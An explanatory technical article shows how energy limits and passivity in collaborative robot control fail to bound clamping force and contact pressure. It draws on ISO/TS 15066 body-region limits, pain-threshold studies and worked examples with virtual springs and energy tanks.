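# Injury and damage by robots whose energy is limited: clamping, sustained pressure, sharp tools and harmful tasks

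## What passivity and energy limits guarantee

Collaborative robots are robot arms that work next to people without a fence between them. Contact with people, intended or not, is part of their normal use, so engineers need a way to keep it harmless. One approach with a long history in robotics is to control how much energy the robot can hold and how much it can pass on. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of the safety limits for such robots, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) call energy "a natural and physically interpretable measure of potential risk".

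Passivity means that a system never gives out more energy than it has stored and received. An energy budget is an upper limit on the energy that a controller may put into the robot or hold in its virtual springs (explained below). Both work as their designers claim, but a robot that satisfies both can still crush a hand, because pressing hard takes little energy and the robot needs no more to keep pressing.

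### Force, work and energy

A force is a push or a pull. Its unit is the newton, and holding up a one-kilogram bag takes about ten of them. Work is force times the distance moved in the direction of the force, so pushing a drawer shut with 10 newtons over 30 centimetres takes 3 joules. Power is the rate of doing work, which comes to force times velocity, in watts:

$$P = F\,v$$

In their handbook chapter on robots that touch things, *Impedance and Interaction Control*, Hogan and Buerger (2005) use the product of force and velocity to define an interaction port, a place where a robot and its surroundings can exchange energy. No power flows through the port if either the force or the velocity is zero.

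A mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. A spring of stiffness $k$ compressed by a distance $x$ pushes back with a force $F = kx$ and stores energy $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, or $F^2/2k$. At a given force, a stiffer spring therefore stores less energy. At 100 newtons, a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre stores 5 joules, while one a hundred times stiffer stores 0.05 joules.

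For a blow, the two stay together. Flesh behaves roughly like a spring, and a robot that runs into it turns kinetic energy into compression. In their 2026 review, Zanella and colleagues derive the permissible speed by setting the energy that goes into the tissue equal to the energy that the tissue holds at the highest tolerable force:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2 = \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}$$

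Here $m_R$ and $m_H$ are the effective masses of the robot and of the body part. If the body part cannot recoil, all of the robot's kinetic energy goes into the tissue. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms moving at a quarter of a metre per second carries 0.125 joules. If it hits a body part that cannot recoil and has a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre (a round figure for illustration), the force peaks at about 112 newtons. Halving the speed halves the peak force. An energy limit on a blow can therefore be converted into a force limit if the stiffness is known.

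However, the derivation holds only if no outside force acts on the two bodies while they collide. A motor that keeps pushing after the impact violates this condition.

### Why engineers want a passive robot

A robot arm that is steady in free air can start to shake when it touches something. Hogan and Buerger show this with a robot modeled as a single mass $m$ with friction $b$. Its position controller has a proportional gain $K_p$ and an integral gain $K_I$, which makes it push harder the longer an error lasts. Alone, the robot is stable as long as $K_I < bK_p/m$. Once it grasps an object of mass $m_e$, the condition tightens to $K_I < bK_p/(m+m_e)$, and for any fixed gains there is an object heavy enough to violate it. In their other example, a robot with force feedback is stable by itself but unstable against a sufficiently stiff spring. Nobody can list in advance everything a robot will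 touch, so testing it alone doesn't show that it will be stable in contact.

Passivity makes the list unnecessary. In symbols, a robot is passive if at every time $t$

$$E(t) - E(0) \;\le\; \int_0^t F(s)\,v(s)\,ds$$

where $E$ is the energy stored in the robot and its controller, $F$ is the force of the surroundings on the robot, and $v$ is the velocity at the point of contact. The product $Fv$ counts as positive when energy flows into the robot. In words, as Groothuis, Folkertsma and Stramigioli (2018), in *A General Approach to Achieving Stability and Safe Behavior*, put it, the stored energy never exceeds the initial amount plus whatever came in from outside. And since stored energy cannot fall below zero, nobody can get more out of the robot than it started with plus what they put in.

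When a passive robot is coupled to a passive object, such as a table or a mass on a spring, neither can generate energy. They can only exchange it, so their total energy cannot grow, and a vibration between them cannot grow either. Damping anywhere in the coupled system, such as friction, makes the vibration die out.

The converse also holds, which is why many control engineers treat passivity as compulsory. Colgate and Hogan proved in 1988, for simple linear systems, that a robot which stays stable against every passive environment must itself be passive. In *Converse passivity theorems*, Khong and van der Schaft (2017) extended the proof to nonlinear systems and showed that the robot must be strictly passive, meaning that it loses at least a little energy along the way. If a controlled robot is not passive, some harmless combination of springs and masses will destabilise it.

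Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), who work in the passivity tradition, report criticisms of this "passivity as must" position in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*. A walking robot needs a continuous supply of energy and cannot be passive. A controller designed for every environment may also perform poorly in the one where it operates. People are a further complication because their muscles generate energy. Groothuis and colleagues answer that a robot interacting with an active partner also needs enough damping to absorb the energy the partner adds.

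The stability proof for passive robots puts no limit on the force a robot can apply to a trapped hand, because the proof does not depend on the size of the robot's response. Its users normally count this as an advantage. Hogan and Buerger point out that passivity need not reduce performance, because in principle the robot "may be infinitely stiff or infinitely compliant" and the coupled system is still stable.

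### The virtual spring

The standard way to build a passive robot is impedance control, which Hogan proposed in 1985. The motors imitate a spring and a damper that connect the robot's hand to a target position:

$$F = K\,(x_0 - x) + B\,(v_0 - v)$$

The target is at $x_0$ and moves with velocity $v_0$, the hand is at $x$ and moves with velocity $v$, and $K$ and $B$ are the stiffness and damping the engineer chose. The spring exists only in software, but the force is real and grows with the distance between hand and target. When an obstacle stops the hand, the robot presses on it with a force that depends on how far the target lies beyond the obstacle. If the target is 10 centimetres below a table top and the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, the robot presses on the table with 100 newtons and the virtual spring holds 5 joules.

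With a fixed target and constant stiffness, this arrangement is as passive as a real spring and damper. Software can load the spring, and so add energy, by moving the target or raising the stiffness.

Energy budgets for such controllers therefore usually count both the kinetic energy of the arm and the energy in the virtual spring. The controller in *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly* (2023) caps their sum and also limits power. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) calculates its limit on energy transfer as $F^2/2k$, where $F$ is the permissible force on a body part and $k$ is the stiffness of that part. Counting the spring's energy is an improvement, because a stretched spring keeps its energy when the arm stands still. But the force that corresponds to a given energy still depends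 on the stiffness of the virtual spring. One joule corresponds to 20 newtons at a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and to 200 newtons at 20,000 newtons per metre. How well an energy limit protects a clamped hand therefore has to be measured.

### The energy tank

Many controllers do not resemble a spring and damper. A learned policy, for instance, is a controller trained to turn sensor readings and instructions into commands, and nobody can tell by inspecting it whether it is passive. An energy tank can make any controller passive without changing the controller itself. The tank is a software account that the robot debits for the work its controller does. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (Zanella, Palli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that runs in discrete time steps.

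The engineer starts by putting a balance $e_0$, in joules, into the account. At each step the policy commands a set of joint torques $w_k$ (torque is the rotational counterpart of force), and the motors apply them for the length of the step. The software then reads how far the joints have turned, from $q_k$ to $q_{k+1}$, and subtracts the work done:

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - w_k^{\top}(q_{k+1} - q_k)$$

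This is force times velocity, added up over the step. The sum is exact if the torque stays constant during the step and the position sensor is at the motor. When a joint turns against its torque, the product is negative and the motor absorbs energy. Some tanks add this energy to the balance, but the 2023 design ignores it, so its balance can only fall. When the balance reaches a small threshold, the software sets the commanded torques to zero. The controller can therefore never put more energy into the robot than the starting balance, whatever the policy does, and the passivity inequality follows.

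The tank's starting energy is difficult to choose. Zanella and colleagues suggest running the trained policy without a tank and recording the most energy it uses. They did this in simulation over 100 attempts with a seven-joint arm that had learned to open a door, then added a force field that disturbed the arm. The tank stopped the policy's energy use at the recorded maximum, whereas without the tank it could grow without bound. An empty tank can therefore also serve as an alarm that the task is not going normally.

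Every command passes through unchanged until the tank's balance runs out. According to the 2023 paper, a tank with a very large balance still satisfies the inequality, but the method then "reduces to a trick to formally prove passivity". Califano and colleagues warn against confusing passivity with safety, because a full tank can release its energy within a very short time, as a violent movement. Groothuis and colleagues likewise argue that a limited amount of energy can injure a person if it arrives in the wrong way. The usual remedy is to limit power as well as energy. A force that releases no energy is a different failure from energy released too fast, and it follows directly from the debit rule.

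### A held force costs nothing

Suppose a robot presses a person's hand against a table with 100 newtons and nothing moves. The velocity is zero, so the power is $100 \times 0 = 0$ watts. The joint positions do not change between steps, $q_{k+1} = q_k$, so nothing is debited from the energy balance. The balance is the same after an hour as after the first second, and the cut-off never triggers. The passivity inequality also holds throughout, as $0 \le 0$, because the stored energy has not changed and no energy has crossed the point of contact. The calculation gives the same result for a force of 1,000 newtons.

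The motors draw current and warm up all this time, but the tank counts only mechanical work at the joints, not the electrical energy that turns into heat.

One can object that a real hand gives way. It does, and the robot pays for the squeeze while the force builds up. With the stiffness assumed earlier, 100 newtons compress the tissue by 2 millimetres, which takes 0.1 joules. That is the work of lifting a one-kilogram part by one centimetre. So an engineer could in principle stop the squeeze by giving the tank less than 0.1 joules and never refilling it. But the 4-kilogram arm from the earlier example needs 0.125 joules merely to reach a quarter of a metre per second, and the tank would be empty before the arm got going. Lifting the one-kilogram part by 30 centimetres takes about 3 joules, thirty times the cost of the squeeze. Any balance large enough for useful work also covers the squeeze,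 after which holding on is free. (Soft tissue goes on yielding slowly under load, so in practice there are small further debits, but they too are tiny next to the cost of ordinary work.)

A limit on power fails for the same reason. A robot that isn't moving delivers no power however hard it pushes, and even at one millimetre per second a push of 100 newtons delivers only a tenth of a watt. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) applies both limits to a learned policy. Its safety layer computes the power $p$ as the absolute value of force times velocity, then multiplies the policy's command by a factor between 0 and 1 that may not exceed $P_{\max}/p$ or a similar ratio for the energy left in the tank. As $p$ approaches zero, both ratios rise far above 1 unless the tank is nearly empty, so neither reduces the command. If the formula uses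 the robot's actual velocity, the safety layer therefore lets the policy push with full force on an immovable object.

Some designers therefore measure force separately. In *PaCo-VLA*, Cao, Li and You (2026) put an energy tank and other checks around a vision-language-action model, a neural network that works out robot actions from camera images and written instructions. They state that passivity constrains energy exchange "rather than peak instantaneous force", and they add a force and torque monitor that can slow the robot, make it retreat or stop it.

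The PaCo-VLA paper shows that a robot can exceed force or torque limits without violating passivity. It compared six controllers in simulated trials of plugging in a connector, with 192 trials each. None of the six violated passivity, but five had trials that broke the safety limits. This happened in 4.7 per cent of trials for PaCo-VLA itself and in about one trial in 192 for a plain energy tank. The safety limits cover force, torque and passivity, so the breaches must have been of force or torque. These shares are small, and the robot was pushing on a plug, not a person, but all of those trials would have passed a test of passivity alone.

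### What the total leaves out

Force is the most obvious quantity missing from an energy total, but force alone does not determine the injury either. Injury also depends on contact pressure, which is force divided by contact area. Fifty newtons spread over 50 square centimetres of palm produce 1 newton per square centimetre, which is barely noticeable. The same force on a hundredth of a square centimetre of blade produces 5,000. In the 2026 review, Zanella and colleagues compare a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy. The needle produces more than 1,000 newtons per square centimetre and a sharp pain, while the ball produces less than 50 and a dull pain or none. When a gripper picks up a knife, the contact area shrinks by orders of magnitude, but the energy total does not change.

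An energy threshold combines force and duration in one number only while the tissue is still giving way, although the same review claims that it does so even for sustained contact. Once the tissue stops giving way, the arm does no more work on it, so ten minutes under the arm count for as much energy as ten seconds. A person whose chest is under the arm may survive ten seconds but not ten minutes. Force multiplied by time keeps growing, but that product is impulse, which an energy tank does not record.

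The total also does not depend on what the robot is touching or doing. A push that leaves a steel bracket undamaged can break an egg. Lowering a plastic bowl onto a lit hob takes the same work as lowering it onto a worktop, but the hob can melt the bowl.

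## The industrial rule: separate limits for a blow and for a clamp

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, now comes with limits on the force and contact pressure that a robot may apply to each part of the body. For most parts, the limits for a lasting clamp are half those for a short blow. The early version did not distinguish between clamps and blows. According to Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2007), it allowed a robot to work next to people if the robot met any one of three conditions: its hand moved at no more than 0.25 metres per second, its power stayed within 80 watts, or its static force stayed within 150 newtons.

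A robot had to meet only one of the conditions, so a slow robot faced no force limit. The power condition also allowed large forces at low speed, because power is force times velocity. A limit of 80 watts allows 320 newtons at 0.25 metres per second and 8,000 newtons at 0.01 metres per second. Only the 150-newton condition restricted a robot already pressing on someone, and a manufacturer could avoid it by keeping the robot slow.

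Haddadin and colleagues worked at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, and their own complaint was that the conditions were too strict. They had run robots of very different weights into a crash-test dummy or a simplified copy of its head. Even a KUKA KR500, which weighs 2,350 kilograms, had only a 3.6 per cent chance of causing a serious head injury at 3.7 metres per second, going by the Head Injury Criterion from car crash testing. Above a certain robot mass, extra mass hardly raised the score. A free head moves away once it has reached the robot's speed, and it makes little difference how much robot is still behind it. (The criterion mostly reflects how hard the head accelerates. The same tests produced forces high enough to break bones in the face.)

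When the head is against a wall, the robot's full mass contributes to the force of the impact. The DLR team simulated robots hitting a clamped upper jaw, which breaks at about 660 newtons, at 2 metres per second. The force reached 1,200 newtons with DLR's lightweight arm, 5,100 with a 235-kilogram industrial robot and 23,600 with the KR500. The model is no longer valid once the bone breaks, so the larger figures only show the trend. At 1 metre per second, the lightweight arm produced 600 newtons, which is below the breaking force. A single speed limit is therefore too strict for a light arm in open space and too lenient for a heavy one next to a wall.

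### Two limits for every part of the body

In 2016 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that share a workspace with people. Of the four ways of sharing it describes, power and force limiting is the one that deals with contact between a moving robot and a person. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO carried the contact limits over unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2 in 2025. The new edition no longer calls a robot collaborative by itself, only an application, which means the robot together with its tool, workpiece and surroundings. This makes sense for clamping, because a person can be trapped between the robot and a nearby table. Robotiq, a manufacturer of grippers, points out that Annex M is informative rather than normative, but that the industry still uses its limits as the benchmark.

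*Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), also lists the full set of numbers. It gives a pressure limit for each of 29 points on the body and a force limit for each of 12 larger regions, and a robot must stay within both. The pressure limit is meant for edges and corners. A force limit is also needed because wide or padded surfaces can load the deeper tissue while keeping the pressure on the skin low.

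| Body region | Force in a lasting clamp (N) | Peak pressure in a lasting clamp (N/cm²) | Force in a short blow (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 280 | 75 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 180–190 | 320 | 40 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 190–220 | 300 | 30 |

The pressure limits are ranges because each region contains several measuring points. A blow may reach twice the force and pressure allowed for a clamp, except on the skull, forehead and face, where the lower limits apply from the start. A contact counts as a blow (transient contact) for its first half second. After that it counts as quasi-static, and the robot must stay within the lower limits for as long as it presses.

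The contact area determines which of the two limits a robot reaches first. On the back of the hand, an evenly distributed force of 140 newtons reaches the pressure limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre when the contact area is about three quarters of a square centimetre. If the area is smaller, the robot reaches the pressure limit first. According to DGUV, clamping of the hands and lower arms determines the design of most systems, and pressure is usually the critical quantity because of the edges of tools and workpieces.

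### Where the numbers come from

The limits go back to recommendations that German accident insurers compiled before ISO wrote its technical specification, as DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* recounts. The recommendations, which drew on a literature search, ruled out bleeding wounds, fractures and lasting damage to the skeleton, but not pain.

Researchers at the University of Mainz then measured pain thresholds, meaning the lowest loads that subjects felt as painful. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises the study. The team tested 100 healthy adults between 18 and 66 at 29 places on the body, in three rounds. An instrument pressed a probe against the skin with steadily increasing force, and a film on the probe recorded the distribution of pressure.

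Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, but the most sensitive tenth felt pain at 35 newtons or less and the least sensitive tenth only above 102 newtons. The corresponding peak pressures ranged from 84 to 341 newtons per square centimetre. On the chewing muscle, the median threshold was only 15 newtons.

The pressure limits in the rule are the third quartile of these measurements, so three quarters of the subjects felt pain at or below the limit. A robot that presses right at the limit will therefore hurt most people a little. It is unlikely to injure them, since the Mainz team counted only 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, all on the pelvis, the upper leg or the calf. The team concluded that pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping in healthy people.

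DGUV's research institute instead took the force limits from 180 published sources. They mark the force below which even the lowest grade of injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale does not occur. This is why the limit for the hand is 140 newtons, although nine in ten Mainz subjects felt pain in the fingertip at 102 newtons or less. The Mainz forces were also measured with one particular probe. A wider surface can press with more force before it reaches the same pressure, and with a small surface the pressure limit is reached first.

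The committee based the doubling for short blows on older publications, which give a factor of at least two and usually more, rather than on the Mainz study. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014), the full report on that study, states that the researchers investigated clamping and crushing, not impacts. The Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, tested volunteers with impacts for this purpose only later. DGUV reports that the institute swung a pendulum against them and raised its energy until they felt slight pain. In the Mainz clamping tests, the researchers had increased the force instead.

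The Mainz sample contains no children and nobody over 66. It also contains no sick people, and the summary warns against applying the results to them without further evidence. Of the hundred subjects, 40 were metal workers, who had higher thresholds than the others, and 57 were men, who had higher thresholds than the women. The sample is reasonable for a factory, but it provides no limits for a robot in a home with a toddler. DGUV's guide excludes household, service and medical robots from its scope.

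The limit for a lasting clamp is also the same after one second as after an hour. The measurements ended when the pain began, so we can learn little from them about the effect of the same pressure after ten minutes. Zanella and colleagues note that current standards include little about sustained contact, where repeated or prolonged loading can strain tissue, joints and muscles without any collision.

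### From force to energy

The rule also contains a conversion from force to energy, which many energy-limiting controllers use. It treats the tissue as a spring of stiffness $k$, so the energy follows from the average force and the compression $x$:

$$U = \frac{F}{2}\,x = \frac{F^2}{2k}$$

For the hand, $F$ is 140 newtons and $k$ is 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 newtons per metre. The tissue gives way by about 1.9 millimetres, and

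$$U = \frac{140^2}{2 \times 75{,}000} \approx 0.13 \text{ joules}$$

At the clamping limit, the energy is 0.32 joules for the lower arm and 0.38 joules for the upper arm. Energy rises with the square of the force, so the doubled force limit for a blow gives four times the energy, or 0.52 joules for the hand.

These values limit how fast the robot may be moving when it makes contact, but not what its motors do afterwards. Suppose a 4-kilogram arm moves towards a trapped hand at one centimetre per second. It carries 0.0002 joules, less than a six-hundredth of the limit, so it would pass a check of its kinetic energy. If the motors then keep pushing until the force reaches 500 newtons, the tissue holds 1.7 joules, nearly all of it supplied by the motors after contact began.

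In practice, a lasting clamp needs its own limit, in newtons, even if the energy limit also counts the motors' work. If motion and motors together could never put more than 0.13 joules into the hand, the force would stop at 140 newtons, but only if the hand is no stiffer than the table assumes. At twice that stiffness, the same energy produces 198 newtons. Such a small total allowance is also too little for useful work, as with the energy tank.

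ISO has drafted the same division for machinery in general. A powered door, for example, can also hit someone and then keep pressing. ISO's draft technical report *Safety of machinery* (2025) has one table for impulsive contact and another for quasi-static contact. The impulsive limits are 0.18 joules per square centimetre and 44 newtons for contacts that may happen any number of times, and 1 joule per square centimetre and 120 newtons for contacts that happen to the same person at most once a day. The quasi-static table limits force to 22 and 43 newtons for the same two cases. It also limits pressure, but not energy.

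These forces are far below the 110 to 220 newtons that the robot rule allows for a clamp on the same parts of the body, so the two committees disagree about how much pressing is acceptable. The draft covers only adults and excludes sharp edges and everything above the shoulders. It is not in force, because ISO referred it back to its technical committee after the vote in 2025.

### A hand that cannot recoil

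How much of a robot's kinetic energy ends up in the tissue depends on whether the body part can move away. A robot of effective mass $m_R$ and speed $v$ hits a body part of effective mass $m_H$ that is at rest. At the moment of greatest compression both move at the same speed, which follows from the conservation of momentum:

$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v$$

The kinetic energy that has disappeared by then is in the tissue:

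$$U = \frac{1}{2}m_R v^2 - \frac{1}{2}(m_R+m_H)\,v_*^2 = \frac{1}{2}m_R v^2 \cdot \frac{m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

The last fraction is the share of the robot's energy that the tissue must absorb. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) quotes an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms for the hand from a late draft of ISO 10218-2. If a 4-kilogram arm hits a free hand, the share is 0.6/4.6, or 13 per cent. The rest stays in the motion of the arm and hand. If the hand lies on a table and cannot move away, $m_H$ is effectively infinite and the share is 1.

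To keep the force on a trapped hand within 140 newtons, the 4-kilogram arm can hit it at no more than 0.26 metres per second. For the same 140 newtons, the formula for a free hand gives 0.71 metres per second. If an engineer uses that higher speed where the hand can get trapped, the force on the hand peaks at about 390 newtons, even if the motors do nothing after the impact. This is above even the 280-newton limit for a blow.

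Zanella and colleagues criticise the rule because it lowers the permissible force for a clamp but still uses a formula that assumes the body part can recoil. They recommend comparing the robot's entire kinetic energy with the tissue limit wherever a person could get trapped. To see how much this would slow a robot, they calculated permissible speeds for a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, in many positions. For the hand, the average was 2.21 metres per second for a free blow and about a quarter of that for a possible clamp. For the thigh, the average for a possible clamp was about half that for a free blow.

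Because of this omission, the rule's formula is least adequate for the hand, the part of the body most likely to be in the way. Halving the force limit halves the permissible speed, which accounts for nearly the whole drop for the thigh. The rule already gives the thigh an effective mass of 75 kilograms, because a standing person cannot pull it back, so treating it as immovable changes very little. The hand is light, so treating it as immovable halves its permissible speed again.

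In practice, the test procedure partly makes up for this. DGUV instructs manufacturers in its guide to measure the force with a spring-loaded device fixed in place, even when testing for a free blow. The device cannot recoil, so it would measure the full 390 newtons from the arm in the example, and the arm would fail. DGUV also requires any brief peak in a clamp to stay within the limits for a blow, while the remaining force must meet the lower limits. The gap that Zanella and colleagues describe therefore concerns designers who rely on a calculated speed, as most energy-limiting controllers also do.

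Part of the early standard also survives. According to Thumm and colleagues, the 2024 draft contains a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below 0.25 metres per second counts as safe. They object that this lets heavy robots exceed the force limits and that it suits only blunt surfaces. A calculation supports the first objection. The peak force on a trapped hand is $v\sqrt{k\,m_R}$, so at 0.25 metres per second an effective mass of 4.2 kilograms is enough to reach 140 newtons. The 235-kilogram robot from the DLR tests had an effective mass of 67 kilograms, which gives 560 newtons.

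### An energy check before contact, a force sensor after it

Thumm and colleagues built SARA shield, a safety system that predicts whether a contact would be a clamp. Many times a second, the software calculates every position the robot could reach in the next moments and every position the person could reach, assuming that no body part moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. If the two regions overlap, contact is possible. If the person's region also touches a table, a wall or a second part of the robot, the contact might be a clamp.

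The software can rule out a clamp in some of these cases, because the gap is wider than the body part or the robot is moving away from the surface. For the size of the body part, the team uses a value that 95 per cent of people do not exceed. If one hand could end up on top of the other, the software treats the two as a single, thicker body part with the lower of their limits.

The software then compares the kinetic energy of the relevant robot part with a limit specific to the body part, the type of contact and the shape of the tool. Before the robot carries out any movement, the software checks it together with a braking manoeuvre that would follow it. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. For a narrow edge against the hand, the limit is 0.02 joules in a clamp and 0.375 joules in a free contact, nearly 19 times as much. The team had to take such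 limits from injury experiments because no ISO standard gives force limits for sharp contacts.

For a blunt tool, the limit on the hand is 0.49 joules in both cases, a value from the ISO draft. At a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, this corresponds to 271 newtons. The energy check therefore allows a blunt robot to hit a trapped hand with 271 newtons, which is within the 280 newtons that the rule allows at first. But the rule also requires the force to drop to 140 newtons within half a second, and the energy check cannot enforce this because the robot is then standing still and has no kinetic energy.

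The team therefore added a force sensor at the robot's hand and a simple reaction that starts within 100 milliseconds of contact. Collision sensors respond too slowly to soften the initial peak, so the robot has to be moving slowly enough before contact. The reaction is still fast enough to end a clamp well before the half second is over.

In the tests, a Schunk arm pressed against a certified measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. Four tool shapes were each tested on five body parts, five times per combination, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit for the initial force peak. For the three sharper shapes, the force limits were calculated from the energy limits with the rule's own conversion, so these tests confirm that the robot kept to its energy limit, but not that the limit protects skin. For free contacts, the arm hit a pendulum of varying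 mass, and the energy the pendulum picked up always stayed below the set limit.

Telling clamps from free blows also saves time, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to do it as well as a medical one. The team recorded six people doing five kinds of manual work and simulated the robot among them. When the software separated the two cases, the robot with a blunt tool completed 92.6 per cent of the movement it would have completed without any protection. This fell to 82.3 per cent when the software treated every possible contact as a clamp, and to 38.5 per cent at a constant limit of 0.25 metres per second.

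The method depends on knowing where the person and the fixed surfaces are. In the experiments, a motion-tracking system supplied the person's position, except in the clamping tests, where the researchers entered it by hand. The method also assumes that nobody actively moves into harmful contact with the robot. Its protection against lasting pressure is even more limited, because a force sensor at the robot's hand does not detect a person's arm stuck behind the robot's elbow. To detect that, the robot would have to measure the load in its joints or motors, and even then, stopping would not by itself release the person.

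## A hand pressed against a table by a spring-like controller

Designers of energy-limiting controllers often take their energy limits from the industrial rule, which protects a clamped hand with limits on force and pressure. In *Energy budgets for coordinate invariant robot control in physical human–robot interaction*, Lachner, Allmendinger and colleagues (2021) proposed an impedance controller that limits the robot's energy. They count collisions and clamping as the two major hazards of physical work with robots, and they argue that the current certification process does not, in general, guarantee safe behaviour. Safety measures usually depend on coordinates, because engineers monitor the speed in a certain direction or predict the force at a certain point. In an unstructured workspace, nobody can foresee every direction and point that will matter. Since a robot's energy is the same in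 any coordinates, the team proposes to reduce the safety settings to a single value, a safe energy budget.

A single value is hard to choose because the same push can be harmless or painful depending on the shape of the contact. Suppose a hand lies on a table, so that it cannot recoil, and the robot presses on it with one of two flat squares. One has sides of 2 cm (an area of 4 cm²) and the other has sides of 6 mm (0.36 cm²).

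With the larger surface, the robot first reaches the rule's force limit of 140 newtons, when the pressure is 35 newtons per square centimetre. With the smaller one, it first reaches the pressure limit for the back of the hand, 190 newtons per square centimetre, when the force is 68 newtons. Real contacts press harder at their edges than in the middle, so the robot may reach the pressure limit sooner.

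### How the spring winds up

Lachner's online summary of the work, *Energy-aware robot control in physical human-robot interaction*, describes how energy passes from the robot's program to the person. As the arm starts to move, the virtual spring's energy turns into kinetic energy, and in a collision some of that goes into the person. If the person's hand is trapped, the robot comes to rest against it, so the kinetic energy is close to zero and only the virtual spring acts on the person.

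However, the program keeps moving the target. Because the target is a point in software, it continues at its planned speed through the person's hand and into the table while the robot stays where it is. The force grows with the distance between the target and the robot. If the virtual spring has a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre and the target moves at 5 centimetres per second, the force rises by about 250 newtons every second. It passes 140 newtons after little more than half a second, when the target is 2.8 centimetres past the point of contact. After two seconds it is around 500 newtons, if the motors are strong enough.

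A limit on kinetic energy has no effect here because the arm is standing still. An energy tank that debits the work done at the joints records only the work of compressing the hand by a few millimetres. The virtual spring's energy is 2 joules when the force reaches 140 newtons, but it exists only in the software until the hand comes free and the motors drive the arm rapidly towards its target. Without damping, 2 joules would accelerate an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms to 1 metre per second.

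Counting the spring's energy, as Lachner and colleagues do, is useful because a budget for it limits how violently the robot moves after the hand comes free. Whether the budget also limits the force on the hand before then depends on the spring's stiffness.

### Two joules in three different springs

For a virtual spring of stiffness $K$ that holds the energy $E$, the spring formula gives a force of

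$$F = \sqrt{2KE}$$

For a given energy, the force therefore rises with the square root of the stiffness. The following table applies the formula to a spring that holds 2 joules and divides the force by each of the two contact areas.

| Stiffness of the virtual spring (N/m) | Distance from robot to target (cm) | Force (N) | Pressure on 4 cm² (N/cm²) | Pressure on 0.36 cm² (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
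| 1,000 | 6.3 | 63 | 16 | 176 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 141 | 35 | 393 |
| 20,000 | 1.4 | 283 | 71 | 786 |

All three robots stay within an energy budget of 2 joules. The softest also stays within the force and pressure limits for the hand, though only narrowly on the smaller area. The middle one slightly exceeds the force limit and, on the smaller area, presses with twice the permitted pressure. The stiffest presses with twice the permitted force and four times the permitted pressure.

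An engineer can turn the calculation round and ask which budget would keep the hand safe. If $A$ is the contact area, $F_{\lim}$ the force limit and $p_{\lim}$ the pressure limit, the force must stay below the smaller of $F_{\lim}$ and $p_{\lim}A$, and the budget follows:

$$E_{\max} = \frac{\left[\min(F_{\lim},\; p_{\lim}A)\right]^2}{2K}$$

For the 0.36-square-centimetre contact, this gives 2.3 joules at a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, 0.47 joules at 5,000 and 0.12 joules at 20,000. An energy budget therefore limits force only if the designer also sets a maximum stiffness, and it limits pressure only if the designer sets a minimum contact area as well.

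The designer can easily set the stiffness in software, but the contact area depends on which edge of the robot, tool or workpiece touches the person. Zanella and colleagues note in their 2026 review that the literature lacks controllers that actively manage contact area during an interaction. Until somebody builds one, the designer has to assume that the sharpest edge that could reach the hand will touch it, or pad that edge.

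The 2-joule example is somewhat unfair to designers who take their budget from the industrial rule. The rule's energy value is $F_{\lim}^2/2k$, where $k$ is the stiffness of the tissue, and for a clamped hand it comes to 0.13 joules. If the designer uses the same value as the limit for the virtual spring, the force becomes

$$F = F_{\lim}\sqrt{\frac{K}{k}}$$

The pressing force stays below the limit as long as the virtual spring is softer than the hand. The rule sets the hand's stiffness at 75,000 newtons per metre, well above that of all three springs in the table. With 0.13 joules, they push with 16, 36 and 72 newtons. The rule's energy value was meant for blows, but here it also keeps the force below the limit. On the smaller contact area, however, the stiffest spring produces a pressure of about 200 newtons per square centimetre, slightly more than the back of the hand should bear.

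The safety margin costs strength. A robot whose virtual spring can push with only 16 newtons cannot press a part into place with 50, and it sags under any load heavier than about 1.6 kilograms that its gravity compensation does not already carry. (Gravity compensation is the part of the controller that holds up the arm's own weight and that of any load it knows about.)

### One joule in a tank

The same amount of energy allows a much larger force if the engineer counts it at the joints instead of in the virtual spring. Take a robot with an energy tank that has 1 joule left, enough to lift a one-kilogram part by 10 centimetres. The robot rests against a trapped hand and slowly increases its push. Because it hardly moves, almost all the work it does goes into compressing the hand, which at 75 newtons per millimetre can take up

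$$F = \sqrt{2 \times 75{,}000 \times 1} \approx 387 \text{ newtons}$$

before the tank is empty. By then the flesh has given way by 5 millimetres, if it still behaves like a linear spring at such a load. The force is 2.8 times the limit for a clamp. It also exceeds the 280 newtons that the rule allows for the first half second.

The controller can hold the hand at 380 newtons indefinitely without drawing more energy from the tank. If it tries to push harder, the tank runs out and the arm lets go. So the tank does limit the force, but the limit depends on how much energy the last task left over and on how stiff the hand is. The same joule would press a hand twice as stiff with 548 newtons.

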